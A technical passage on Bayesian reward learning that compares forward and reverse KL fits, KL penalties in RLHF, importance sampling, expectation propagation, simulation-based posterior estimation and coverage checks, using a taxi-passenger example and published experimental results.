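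Uncertainty about how reliably a person chooses can also produce several peaks. Suppose a passenger is equally likely to be careless, with β = 0.5 in the Boltzmann model, or careful, with β = 4. The passenger compares the same two rides a thousand times and prefers the first in 73% of cases. This implies that βd is about 1, where d is the reward gap between the rides, so the gap is about 2 if the passenger is careless and 0.25 if careful. With an N(0, 1) prior on d, these two peaks have probabilities of about 0.53 and 0.47. Repeating the comparison can't distinguish the two cases, but comparing two rides with a known reward gap could.

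Uncertainty about β does not always produce separate humps, because with a continuous range of values they may merge into one long ridge. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) infers the reward weights and a temperature, the inverse of β. It requires the weights to be non-negative and add up to one, which fixes their scale and helps separate strong preferences from careful answers. Under further conditions, the posterior concentrates on a single combination of weights and temperature as comparisons accumulate.

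Demonstrations that involve planning also create peaks, because a small change in w can make a different plan optimal. The log-likelihood is then no longer a sum of concave functions of w. In Ramachandran and Amir's example, an expert who keeps returning to one state may value that state or either of the two states it leads to.

The posterior also has several peaks when a model allows for more than one reward function, as it might if the answers come from people who disagree. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) keeps a posterior over several sets of weights and the share of answers that each explains. If the prior treats the sets alike, swapping their labels doesn't change the posterior, so each separate peak has at least one copy of the same height.

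### Scarce data and a poor fit

The KL divergences minimised in reward model training and in RLHF's policy stage do not compare distributions over reward functions. Maximum likelihood minimises forward KL over preference labels, so its mass-covering property does not imply that reward models are cautious. The policy stage minimises reverse KL over responses, so its mode-seeking property does not imply that RLHF is overconfident about human values.

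| | Fitting q to a posterior | Training a reward model by maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Target | p, which is fixed and known up to a constant | The probabilities behind people's answers, known only through samples |
| Result | A distribution over w | One w |
| What forward KL covers | Plausible reward functions | Answers that people gave |
| Typical source of error | A simple approximating family or a poor optimiser | Too few comparisons, or comparisons that are too alike |
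| What reduces the error | A richer family, a different divergence or more computing | A new question |

In variational inference, the data already determine the target distribution p, so more computing could in principle bring the approximation q closer to p without new data. When a reward model's training comparisons don't show what a passenger thinks of the premium ride, more computing cannot supply that information.

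A Bayesian reward model can have both problems, and each needs a different remedy. In the two-feature example, changing the divergence or the family can at best raise the variance of w₁ + w₂ from 0.18 to the correct 2.0. The higher variance gives the taxi a reason to ask the passenger, but only the passenger's answer reduces the variance to 0.095.

### KL penalties on the policy

Some developers have tried to apply mass covering to policy training by replacing the usual penalty, KL(π||π_ref), with KL(π_ref||π). They want more varied outputs, since reinforcement learning often leaves a language model giving the same few answers. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows why the usual intuition about forward and reverse KL can fail here.

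They ask what the policy would look like if training worked perfectly. With the usual penalty, the best policy is π*, so the relative probability of two outputs is

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂) × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / c)

With the forward penalty, setting the derivative of the objective to zero gives a different optimum:

π(y) = c π_ref(y) / (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward that makes the probabilities add up to one. Both formulas can give several outputs substantial probability or concentrate almost all of it on one, depending on c. Suppose there are only two outputs, which the reference policy produces equally often, with rewards of 1 and 0.9. The probability of the slightly worse output is then:

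| Strength of the penalty, c | Penalty KL(π\|\|π_ref) | Penalty KL(π_ref\|\|π) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.475 | 0.475 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0.01 | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 0.001 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴ | 0.005 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used penalty strength. At that strength, a perfectly trained policy produces the better output at least 99.5% of the time with either penalty. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves more generally that, with the forward penalty, the total probability of all outputs other than the best is at most c(1 − r)/Δ, where c is the penalty strength, r is the reference probability of the best output, and Δ is the difference between the best and second-best rewards. In the example, this bound is 0.005 for c = 0.001.

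The direction of the KL penalty still makes some difference. As c shrinks, the worse output's probability falls exponentially under reverse KL but only in proportion to c under forward KL. This fits an experiment in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), where reverse KL gave better results on mathematics, probably because forward KL kept the outputs more varied than was useful. GX-Chen and colleagues claim only that coverage depends mainly on the penalty's strength, the reward gaps and the reference probabilities.

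At the theoretical optimum, two outputs with equal rewards keep the relative probabilities they had under the reference policy, with either penalty and at any strength. A correct answer that was rare before training therefore stays rare relative to a common one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested this by training a language model to produce either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of penalty strengths, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single answer, in most cases 1, which the original model already favoured. The runs that settled on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, which never makes the rarer of two equally rewarded answers the more likely one, so training noise must also have affected the results.

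The picture of a Gaussian stretched over two humps is a poor guide here for two reasons. First, it assumes a family too simple to contain the target, whereas a language model is very flexible. If the model can represent π*, minimising either KL divergence to π* gives the same policy, and any lack of variety comes from π* itself. Second, adding a forward-KL penalty to a reward is not the same as minimising a forward KL towards a fixed target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the gradients differ in general. Minimising the forward KL towards π* would require training on samples from π*, which developers can approximate by generating many outputs and keeping those with high rewards.

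Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, considers rewards that are 1 for a correct output and 0 otherwise. As c approaches zero, the ideal target becomes the reference policy restricted to correct outputs, which keeps all of their variety. But if the policy family cannot represent that distribution, Dymetman argues, lowering c tends to push training towards a handful of correct outputs, in line with the older intuition about reverse KL. *Pre-training and RL as minimizing KL* also reports that reinforcement learning tended to collapse onto one mode even when its target was as varied as ordinary training text.

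The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) illustrates how supervised fine-tuning, which minimises a forward KL, can preserve less of a model's earlier knowledge than reinforcement learning does, contrary to the usual intuition. In the illustration, the model has one mode for old knowledge and another for a new task. Forward KL favours covering the target distribution, which here contains only the new task, so the forward fit pulls probability away from the old mode. The reverse fit moves the new mode into place and leaves the old one alone.

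GX-Chen and colleagues' remedy is to change the target. Their method adjusts the reward of every output that scores above a threshold, cancelling the effect of the reference probabilities so that all these outputs become equally likely. In the task with two answers, many runs then produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On creative questions, the method with a forward penalty averaged 4.6 distinct kinds of answer, versus 3.9 for a standard algorithm, though a measure of variety in meaning barely changed.

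Even when such methods succeed, variety in a policy's outputs does not measure uncertainty about what people want. Suppose a taxi's policy chooses between music, with an estimated reward of 0.4, and silence, with a reward of 0, and the reference policy picks each half the time. With the usual penalty at c = 1, the best policy plays music on 60% of rides. At c = 0.1, it does so on 98%. The evidence about passengers is the same in both cases, and only c, which the developer chose, differs. The more varied behavior at c = 1 may look like uncertainty, but it gives the taxi no more reason to ask a passenger before turning on the music.

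## Whether forward KL can be minimised in practice

A developer who wants to fit a posterior p over reward functions by minimising forward KL has to estimate an average over p without being able to sample from it. Several methods approximate this average, but some can produce a fit almost as narrow as the one from reverse KL.

Only one term of forward KL, −E_p[log q(w)], depends on q. An optimiser reduces it by moving the parameters of q in the direction

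E_p[∇ log q(w)]

where ∇ is the derivative with respect to those parameters. Statisticians call the quantity inside the average the score. If q is a Gaussian with mean m and variance v, the score for the mean is (w − m)/v, so each w drawn from p pulls the mean towards itself. In the music example p has a mean of 0.4, so the average pull on the reverse fit, N(2, 0.25), is (0.4 − 2)/0.25 = −6.4, which would soon move it towards the hump it leaves out, near −2. But a program knows p only up to the unknown factor P(D), so it cannot compute this average directly.

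### Importance sampling

Self-normalised importance sampling draws from q instead and uses weights to correct for the difference. Each step has four parts:

1. Draw S values of w from the current q.
2. For each value, compute the ratio r = P(D | w) × prior(w) / q(w).
3. Divide every ratio by their total, so that they add up to one.
4. Average the scores using these weights, and move q in the resulting direction.

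P(D) scales every ratio by the same factor, so it cancels in the division. The estimate approaches the true average as S grows, but it is generally biased for any finite S.

Suppose the optimiser has reached N(2, 0.25) in the music example. Only about one draw in 30,000 falls below zero. Nearly all the others lie on the hump that q already covers, where the ratio is almost constant, so each gets a weight of about 1/S. The estimated pull on the mean then averages about zero instead of −6.4, and the fit stays where it is. The ratios can't be used to detect this failure, because they would also be equal if q matched p perfectly.

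Dividing by the total also limits how much one draw can count. With S = 2, a draw can receive at most twice an equal share of the weight, even if p/q is a thousand times larger there than at the other draw. These large ratios are how forward KL penalises q for neglecting a region, so limiting their effect weakens the penalty.

Naesseth and colleagues demonstrated the consequence with a Gaussian q and a skew-normal target (a lopsided bell curve). The correct forward fit has the same mean and variance as the target, 2.06 and 1.55. With two draws per step, importance sampling converged to the wrong values and understated the variance, which is the error people choose forward KL to avoid. More draws reduce the bias, but on a real problem it is hard to know how many are enough.

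If q can match p exactly, the ratios are all equal at the optimum and the bias disappears there. The bias remains when the family is too simple to contain p, which is the case where the direction of KL matters.

Using many draws does not always help. McNamara, Loper and Regier (2024), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Inclusive KL Minimization in Amortized Variational Inference*, tested the method on a posterior shaped like two facing crescents. The fit collapsed almost to a point within 1,000 steps. Drawing half the values from the prior helped, but the fit was still poor. Across their experiments, they found such collapses even with 1,000 draws per step.

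They suggest that this happens because of a "circular pathology", in which the program improves q using draws from q itself. They compared several fits using an objective whose estimated gradient has the same formula, with 10,000 draws and a posterior of variance 0.99. Lower scores are better on this objective, and a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.0001 scored −4.7, beating the exact posterior's 1.4. The algorithm does not minimise this objective directly, so the comparison makes the explanation plausible but does not prove it.

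*Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces* (2026) approximates forward KL with a rescaled bound based on Rényi divergences, which removes the need for samples from p. The bound still uses importance weights, so its accuracy depends on how well the draws cover the posterior.

### Markovian score climbing

Naesseth and colleagues' remedy is to carry one value of w from each step to the next:

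1. Keep the current value and draw S − 1 new ones from q.
2. Compute the ratio r for all S values.
3. Choose one value at random, with probability proportional to its ratio, and make it the current value.
4. Move q in the direction of the score at that value.

The successive values form a Markov chain that, in the long run, visits each region in proportion to its probability under p. Naesseth and colleagues prove that, under regularity conditions, q converges to a local optimum of forward KL, even with few draws per step.

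The retained value can preserve information that q has lost. If the current value is −2 while q is N(2, 0.25), its ratio is about 5 × 10¹³ times that of a typical new draw, so the chain will almost certainly keep it until the score has moved or widened q enough to reach the hump near −2. But if the chain and q both start near 2, new draws almost never reach −2, and the guarantee could take impractically long to matter. A broad starting q avoids this problem in one dimension but is less effective with many weights.

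Naesseth and colleagues also compared the methods on probit regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of features. This is like learning a linear reward from comparisons, but with a normal curve instead of a logistic one. They split each of three datasets into training and test data 100 times and recorded the average share of wrong predictions.

| Dataset | Importance sampling | Expectation propagation | Score climbing, draws from q | Score climbing, draws from prior |
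|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 0.229 | 0.227 | 0.227 | 0.456 |
| Ionos | 0.115 | 0.115 | 0.117 | 0.182 |
| Heart | 0.163 | 0.161 | 0.160 | 0.342 |

The first three methods are practically tied, so the bias of importance sampling did little harm to these predictions. However, the share of wrong answers depends mainly on where q is centred, so it is a poor test of whether q's variance is right. The last column shows that most draws from a broad prior are useless once the data are informative, which is why it is tempting to draw from q instead.

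Score climbing can be slow. McNamara and colleagues tried it on a Gaussian posterior with 50 unknowns, using a family that could match the posterior almost exactly. After 500,000 steps, the average forward KL was still 2,339. Their alternative starts with samples from the prior and introduces the data gradually, without using q to propose values. It reduced the average to 1,387 after 40,000 steps, although each step took more computation. Both results were far above the nearly zero forward KL of a perfect fit.

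Kim and colleagues traced part of the difficulty to step 3. The method uses only one of the S values to update q, so more draws per step do little to reduce the noise in the update. They instead ran several chains in parallel and averaged their scores. On eight regression datasets, with neural networks of roughly 350 to 6,500 weights, this made forward KL competitive with reverse KL. The average log probability of the test data, where higher is better, was −1.92 for forward KL against −2.40 for reverse KL on one dataset, and −2.27 against −2.56 on another. On the dataset with the largest network, reverse KL did better, with 0.13 against −0.09. The older forms of score climbing did worse than reverse KL on most of the datasets, so a comparison of the two directions can depend on the algorithm used to minimise forward KL.

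Large datasets also make forward KL harder to minimise. The log-likelihood is a sum over comparisons, so a small random batch at each step gives an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL gradient. The standard Markov chains used to minimise forward KL need every comparison at every step. Naesseth and colleagues show that if the chain uses the scaled-up likelihood of a random batch, the method minimises forward KL from a distorted posterior.

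A program that can sample from p well enough to fit q with these methods could often use the samples directly to choose an action, without fitting q at all. Fitting q is still useful if the system needs a compact formula or has to make many decisions quickly, but it doesn't avoid the problem of sampling from p.

### Expectation propagation

Expectation propagation avoids sampling by handling one piece of evidence at a time. The posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by one factor for each comparison. The algorithm replaces each factor with a Gaussian one and improves these replacements in turn:

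1. Remove one comparison's Gaussian factor from q.
2. Multiply what remains by that comparison's exact factor.
3. Find the Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as the product, which is its best forward fit.
4. Choose the new factor that turns the remainder into this Gaussian.

The algorithm repeats this for every comparison until the factors stop changing. Each forward KL fit involves only one exact factor, so the averages are often easy to compute.

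Suppose the reward gap d between two options has a N(0, 1) prior, and a person chooses the first option twice. To get exact formulas, let the probability of that choice be Φ(d), where Φ is the standard normal distribution function.

| | Mean of d | Variance of d |
|---|---|---|
| Prior | 0 | 1 |
| After the first comparison | 0.564 | 0.682 |
| After the second comparison | 0.850 | 0.535 |
| After revisiting both until they settle | 0.846 | 0.554 |
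| Exact posterior | 0.846 | 0.559 |

The result is very close to the forward fit, which would match the last row exactly. With the Bradley–Terry model and a linear reward, each factor depends on a single weighted sum, so a one-dimensional numerical integral is enough. A neural network reward function does not allow this simplification. Naesseth and colleagues note that the method needs more derivation for each new model and is difficult to use when the moments have no closed form.

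A sequence of forward fits can still be badly overconfident when the family is factorised. In the earlier example, the passenger's choices show only w₁ − w₂, the value of speed minus the value of smoothness. If the evidence is instead ten measurements of this difference, each equal to zero with noise variance 1, it contains the same information as the single measurement with variance 0.1 in that example. The premium ride is worth taking if w₁ + w₂ is greater than 1.

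| | Variance of each weight | Variance of w₁ + w₂ | Chance that the premium ride is worth it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.52 | 2.0 | 24% |
| One factorised forward fit to all the data | 0.52 | 1.05 | 16% |
| A factorised forward fit after each measurement | 0.12 | 0.23 | 2% |
| Factorised expectation propagation | 0.10 | 0.20 | 1% |
| Factorised reverse fit | 0.09 | 0.18 | 1% |

Each step keeps the correct variances for the distribution it approximates but discards the correlation between the weights. The next step treats the weights as independent, so it counts another measurement of their difference as new evidence about each one. After ten steps the fit is nearly as narrow as the reverse fit, although every step minimised forward KL. Keeping a full covariance matrix would prevent this.

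TrueSkill, Microsoft's system for rating players on Xbox Live, applies expectation propagation to game results. It models each player's performance as skill plus Gaussian noise and assumes that the better performance wins, so a game is a comparison between two players. It stores a mean and a variance for each player but no correlations. Omitting correlations matters less for matchmaking than for the taxi, because only differences in skill predict who will win. In the table above, the sequence of fits gives w₁ − w₂ a variance of 0.23 when the correct value is 0.095, so it overstates the uncertainty about differences. It is overconfident about the sum, which matchmaking doesn't use.

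### Learning from simulated people

Neural posterior estimation gets samples from p by reversing the order of events. Shen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes*, describe the procedure. In reward learning it would work as follows:

1. Draw a reward function w from the prior.
2. Simulate the choices D of a person with that reward function.
3. Repeat this many times to build a set of pairs (w, D).
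4. Train a neural network that takes D as input and outputs a distribution q(w | D), by maximising the average of log q(w | D) over the pairs.

This works because there are two equivalent ways to write the probability of a pair:

P(D) × p(w | D) = prior(w) × P(D | w)

The program samples w from the prior and then simulates choices D given w. Since p(w) p(D | w) = p(D) p(w | D), the w that produced a dataset is also a draw from the posterior given that dataset. Each dataset comes with only one such draw, but the network can also learn from similar datasets. With unlimited pairs of w and D, training minimises the forward KL from p(w | D) to q(w | D), averaged over simulated datasets.

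After training, the network produces a fit for a new person almost immediately. Zammit-Mangion and colleagues call this amortisation, because the initial computation is reused for many fits. It could suit a taxi company that meets thousands of new passengers a day. But training minimises an average, so the network can do well overall but badly for an unusual passenger.

Shen and colleagues applied the method to real human choices, from a survey in which each person chose among digital cameras in 16 tasks. They simulated people with a multinomial logit model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two options. The network predicted each person's last four choices from earlier ones. When it was given only a few, its predictions were much better than those from a model estimated separately for each person.

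They then updated the prior by repeatedly averaging the fitted posteriors of all respondents and training again on people simulated from that average. This version predicted best with nine to twelve choices per person, while the fixed prior did better with few. The study measured predictions rather than coverage of each person's preferences, which nobody can observe directly. Its q was also a factorised Gaussian, which cannot represent correlations between preferences.

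### How often the claimed regions hold the truth

Because the true w is known for each simulated person, researchers can check whether a fit is overconfident. They simulate a person, fit q, and find the smallest region to which q gives, say, 90% probability. They repeat this for many simulated people and calculate the expected coverage, which is the share of regions that contain the true w. At that level, q is overconfident if the coverage is below 90% and conservative if it is above.

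Suppose every simulated case produced the music posterior. The expected coverage would then be:

| Probability claimed | Exact posterior | Forward fit | Reverse fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 90% | 90% | 99% | 54% |
| 99% | 99% | almost 100% | 59% |

The forward fit is conservative at the higher levels but overconfident at 50%, where it does even worse than the reverse fit because its central region lies mostly in the gap between the humps. Calling a method conservative therefore requires specifying the level.

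*A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* (Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues, 2021) measured expected coverage on seven benchmarks, including models of epidemics, queues and colliding black holes. The researchers tested seven methods with budgets of 1,024 to 131,072 simulations. Every method, including neural posterior estimation, whose objective is forward KL, was overconfident on at least one benchmark. Overconfidence was usually worse with small budgets, but large budgets were not guaranteed to remove it.

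In theory, neural posterior estimation covers the posterior because it minimises its average loss over all possible pairs (w, D). In practice, it trains on a finite set of simulated pairs, and a flexible network can lower its training loss by concentrating q(w | D) around the w that generated each D. A reward model that becomes certain of a preference after one comparison overfits in a similar way.

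Some of the methods also use early fits to choose where to simulate next. If an early fit wrongly excludes a region, later rounds may run few simulations there and have little chance to correct the mistake. Hermans and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason why these sequential methods are overconfident.

Averaging the fits of five separately trained networks consistently gave higher coverage than a single network did on average. The fits differ where the training data don't settle the answer, so their average is broader. Some ensembles were still overconfident. Training each network on a random resample of the simulations raised coverage less reliably, possibly because each network then had fewer distinct examples.

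These benchmarks had at most three unknown parameters. Hermans and colleagues expect similar or worse behaviour with more, but they did not test this. The benchmarks also used few simulations, because scientific simulators take a lot of computation. Simulating a Bradley–Terry comparison takes almost none, so a taxi company could generate millions of them. Simulating demonstrations requires planning, so the number of simulations is a more serious constraint there.

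*Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (Delaunoy, 2024) develops two remedies for overconfidence. The first, balancing, adds a training penalty that favours calibrated or underconfident fits, and the fits in experiments were often one or the other. The second uses Bayesian neural networks, which keep a distribution over the network's weights. It also reduced overconfidence, needs no penalty and can work with few simulations. Delaunoy argues that science should prefer too much uncertainty to too little, because too little can lead researchers to reject a correct hypothesis. The same reasoning applies to ruling out a person's true reward function, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch experiments showed that excess uncertainty also makes a robot less useful.

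Laplante, Hikida and colleagues (2026) find weaknesses in both remedies in *Conservative neural posterior estimation via distributionally robust training*. They object that penalties like balancing don't guarantee anything about the size of the error and may make the fit too broad to be informative. Bayesian neural networks require approximating another difficult posterior, the one over network weights. Their method trains the network against the worst set of pairs within a certain distance of the simulated ones. A narrow spike around one training pair then scores badly, because shifting that pair slightly would put it outside the spike. They report better coverage and calibration across their benchmarks when simulations are scarce.

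Good coverage is not enough by itself. Both Hermans and colleagues and Laplante and colleagues point out that the prior has perfect expected coverage. A taxi that ignored everything its passengers did would therefore pass the test. Laplante and colleagues propose a stricter measure, based on the forward KL between the probabilities that p and q give to each region. It is never larger than the full forward KL, which leads to a useful bound:

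|expected coverage − claimed probability| ≤ √(average forward KL / 2)

If the average forward KL is 0.02, coverage can be off by at most 10 percentage points. The same bound holds for reverse KL, so it is a reason to make the divergence small but not to choose one direction over the other.

### The two directions compared

Most comparisons of forward and reverse KL change the algorithm as well as the divergence. Mittal, Bracher and colleagues (2025), in *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation*, come closest to a controlled comparison. They trained networks to turn a dataset into a fitted posterior q, using the same architectures and approximating families for both directions. The forward version learned from simulated pairs of parameters and datasets. The reverse version drew parameters from q and compared q with the likelihood times the prior.

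The results below are for the transformer architecture, and lower numbers are better. "Distance" is the squared Wasserstein distance from posterior samples, which measures how far probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. "Loss" is the average squared error of predictions computed separately from each draw from q. For cluster centres, it is the squared distance from a data point to the nearest centre.

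| Problem | Family | Measure | Prior | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two cluster centres in five dimensions | Flow | Distance | 4.01 | 1.20 | 3.00 |
| Two cluster centres in five dimensions | Flow | Loss | 5.00 | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| One-dimensional nonlinear regression | Gaussian | Loss | 65.9 | 49.7 | 0.42 |
| One-dimensional nonlinear regression | Gaussian | Distance | 11.21 | 11.09 | 11.38 |
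| Linear classification with 100 features | Gaussian | Distance | 16.72 | 14.70 | 12.84 |

In the clustering problem, the fits from forward KL were much closer to the posterior than those from reverse KL, which covered only one arrangement of the centres. But the posterior's second peak is just the first with the centres' labels swapped, so covering it has no practical value here. Reward learning needs a test in which the peaks lead to different recommendations.

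In the nonlinear regression, the forward fit did little better than the prior. Mittal and colleagues suggest that mode averaging may be the reason. A small network that predicts max(0, ax) + max(0, bx) shows how this could happen. With a = 1 and b = −1, it computes |x|. Swapping a and b gives the same function, so the posterior has two equally good peaks. A factorised Gaussian fitted by forward KL has mean 0 and variance of about 1 for both weights. With both weights at their means, the network predicts zero everywhere, and with weights drawn near (1, 1), it predicts zero for every negative x. The reverse fit keeps one peak and predicts almost perfectly.

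Dropping a duplicate peak loses nothing, so the regression result does not show that reverse KL handles real disagreement well. The loss is also a weak measure of overconfidence, because a single maximum-likelihood estimate, which expresses no uncertainty, scored 0.36 on the same problem, slightly better than the reverse fit. Both fits were about as far from the posterior as the prior was. Mittal and colleagues caution that these distances are a crude guide, because the reference samples may not represent the posterior accurately either.

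Of the three problems, linear classification is the closest to learning a linear reward from comparisons. The reverse KL fit was nearer the posterior than the forward KL fit, and its draws classified 68% of cases correctly, compared with 63% for forward KL. Draws from two long-running sampling methods scored 62% and 65%. A fit that is too narrow can beat the posterior on this measure because its draws stay closer to the best single estimate. This may partly explain reverse KL's higher score, but the forward KL fit's greater distance from the posterior suggests that its network was also poorly trained.

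*Learning the Universe* (2026), a cosmology paper, states that in high-dimensional problems forward KL tends to collapse onto dense modes, while reverse KL encourages full coverage. The exact optima for simple families behave the opposite way, so the claim is better read as a warning about training than as a property of the divergences.

Mittal and colleagues also tested the case where the assumed model is wrong. They generated curves from a Gaussian process, a flexible distribution over functions, while the networks assumed a neural network regression. With a Gaussian q, the loss was 14.7 for forward KL and 0.155 for reverse KL. Training the reverse version directly on the Gaussian-process data reduced its loss to 0.066. The large gap between the directions is hard to interpret, because forward KL had already failed at nonlinear regression when the model was correct. The improvement from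 0.155 to 0.066 is more informative, because it reflects a practical advantage of reverse KL, which can train on real datasets without knowledge of the true parameters. Forward KL needs each training dataset to be paired with its true parameters.

### What the simulated human leaves out

No dataset records a person's choices together with their true reward function. A developer who applies neural posterior estimation to human values therefore has to simulate people, assuming both a distribution of reward functions and a model of how people choose. The trained network can cover only reward functions that this simulation produces.

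In a harmless example, the simulation in Shen and colleagues' camera study forces the price weight to be negative, so no simulated person prefers to pay more. If a real buyer took a high price as a sign of quality, the posterior would still give no probability to a positive price weight, and minimising KL in either direction could not change that. Learning the prior from the respondents would not help either. In its ideal form, each update multiplies the old prior by a factor, so a preference that starts with zero probability stays at zero.

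The network may also approximate the posterior badly for real choices that are rare in the simulation, even when the simulation includes the right reward function. Suppose a real passenger always accepts the first ride on the list. Simulated Bradley–Terry passengers would rarely produce that pattern over twenty varied comparisons, so such datasets get almost no weight in the forward-KL average and the network is barely trained on them. Its output for this passenger may be broad, narrow or centred in the wrong place. Training with reverse KL on real choices would make q a better approximation for passengers like this one, but the target would still be the posterior under the assumed model of choice, and that model may be wrong.

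Expected coverage can't detect either problem, because the test cases come from the same simulation as the training pairs. Hermans and colleagues assume that the simulator accurately models the real process. Scientists can sometimes check this assumption by measuring the quantity of interest in another way. A developer modelling human values can check predicted choices against real ones, but has no independent measurement of w to compare with q.

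## Uncertainty measured in learned reward functions

Tests on simulated people can measure more than expected coverage. If the simulated world is small enough, researchers can draw samples from the exact posterior p and check how well a fitted q matches it. Most of this work studies inverse reinforcement learning in gridworlds, small maps where an agent moves one square at a time and each square has a reward.

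### Sampling as the reference

Ramachandran and Amir's sampler, PolicyWalk, proposes reward functions and has to solve a planning problem to find the Q-values for each one. Bajgar, Abate and colleagues (2024), in *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reversed the order. Their sampler, ValueWalk, proposes Q-values and works out the reward from them:

R(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ E[max_b Q(s′, b)]

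Here s′ is the next state and γ is the discount on later rewards. If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8, and γ is 0.9, then the reward is 10 − 7.2 = 2.8. Calculating rewards this way takes far less computation than planning. It also makes the slope of the log posterior easy to compute, so ValueWalk can use Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, which uses the slope to propose distant but still plausible points.

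On a gridworld of nine squares with 50 steps of demonstration, the two samplers' posteriors showed no statistically significant difference for any of the nine rewards. Their speeds differed greatly, especially on larger maps. The table gives the seconds each sampler needed per effective sample, a measure that adjusts for similarity between successive samples.

| Method | 9 squares | 36 squares | 144 squares |
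|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyWalk | 0.86 | 9.0 | 246 |
| PolicyWalk with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo | 0.80 | 4.2 | 18 |
| ValueWalk | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The samples also show a dependence between rewards that a factorised q could not represent. The expert heads for a corner square that has a reward of 10 and ends the episode. But the posterior gives some probability to a mildly negative reward there, because an expert who disliked every other square would also head straight there to end the episode. The corner's reward can therefore be negative only if other rewards are too.

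ValueWalk is still slow on harder problems. On three standard control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, it took between 2 and 19 hours, while Chan and van der Schaar's variational method took 1 to 5 minutes.

### A posterior tied to one value function

Chan and van der Schaar use a neural network to give each reward a Gaussian q with its own mean and variance. They start from KL(q||p) and the usual evidence lower bound, which needs the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations over q. Computing that average would mean solving a planning problem for every sampled reward function. They avoid this by training a single Q-network alongside q, and they maximise a sum over the demonstrated steps of

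log P(a | s, Q) − KL(q||prior) + λ log q(r), where r = Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′)

The reward r is the one implied by the Q-network, and λ sets how strongly the last term pulls q towards r. The demonstrations affect q only through the Q-network. In a true evidence lower bound they would affect q directly, because a q that gave probability to implausible rewards would have a low average likelihood.

A short calculation shows what this does to the spread. Take one reward with prior N(0, 1), let q be N(m, v), and suppose the implied reward r is 0. The best m is then 0, and the terms that contain v are

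½(log v − v) − ½λ log v

Setting the derivative to zero gives v = 1 − λ. With λ = 0.1 the variance is 0.9, with λ = 0.9 it is 0.1, and as λ approaches 1 it shrinks to nothing. The amount of evidence does not appear in the answer. (The threshold of 1 assumes one constraint term for each KL term, and a program that sums them in other proportions will have a different threshold.)

Bajgar and colleagues saw this sensitivity in their 2026 experiments. On a nine-square gridworld with a very wide prior, setting λ to 0.2 gave standard deviations below 0.2 in five squares, where samples from the exact posterior had standard deviations between 40 and 64. Raising λ to 0.5 pushed the standard deviation below 0.001 in eight of the nine squares. Lowering λ to 0.1 gave essentially the prior back.

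Their explanation is that the method ties its rewards to a single estimate of Q. The law of total variance shows why this matters so much:

Var(R) = E[Var(R | Q)] + Var(E[R | Q])

If the Q-values and the environment's dynamics are known, they determine the reward exactly, so the first term is zero. All the uncertainty about rewards is therefore uncertainty about Q, and the method keeps only one Q. Any remaining spread comes from the slack that λ allows.

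Chan and van der Schaar checked their uncertainty in a gridworld by mapping the standard deviation of each reward. It was largest where the expert had rarely gone, as it should be, but they did not compare its size with the exact posterior. On intensive-care records, their method predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the methods they compared it with, but good imitation is weak evidence that a system's uncertainty about the reward is well calibrated.

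### A distribution over value functions

Q-based variational inverse reinforcement learning (Bajgar and colleagues, 2026) fits a distribution over Q-values. For each state and action, a neural network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a short list of numbers called an embedding. A function called a kernel measures how similar two embeddings are, which gives the correlation between their Q-values. Any set of Q-values then has a joint Gaussian distribution.

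The correlations matter because adding the same amount to every Q-value in a state changes none of the predicted choices. Demonstrations can therefore determine the differences between the Q-values without determining their overall level. Suppose two Q-values each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.95. Their difference then has a variance of only 0.1. A factorised forward fit would give the difference a variance of 2. A factorised reverse fit would give each Q-value a variance of about 0.1, which leaves little uncertainty about the overall level even though the demonstrations gave no information about it.

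Computing rewards from Q-values requires the maximum over the next state's actions, and the maximum of several Gaussians is not Gaussian. The method uses Charles Clark's 1961 approximation, which takes the actions one at a time and replaces each maximum with a Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. For two independent N(0, 1) values, for example, the maximum has mean 0.56 and variance 0.68. Matching the mean and variance in this way is a forward-KL fit, so a method that most people would classify as reverse KL also uses forward KL in these small steps.

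The loss that training minimises is

−Σ log E_q[P(a | s, Q)] + KL(q_R||prior)

where q_R is the distribution over rewards that follows from q. This resembles the evidence lower bound, with one difference. The bound averages the logarithm of each choice's probability, whereas this loss takes the logarithm of the average. The average probability has a convenient approximate formula, and Bajgar and colleagues report that estimating the bound by sampling made training slower and the resulting policies worse.

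The change can make q too broad. Suppose an expert faces the same one-step choice between two actions 100 times and picks each 50 times. Let the reward gap d have prior N(0, 1), with β = 1. The exact posterior is narrow, with a variance of about 0.04, because the even split is strong evidence that the actions are about equally good. But any q that is symmetric about zero, however wide, gives each action an average probability of ½, which minimizes the first term of the loss. The KL term is zero if q equals the prior, so the best fit is the prior itself, with variance 1, no matter how many evenly split choices the expert makes.

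### Calibration in gridworlds

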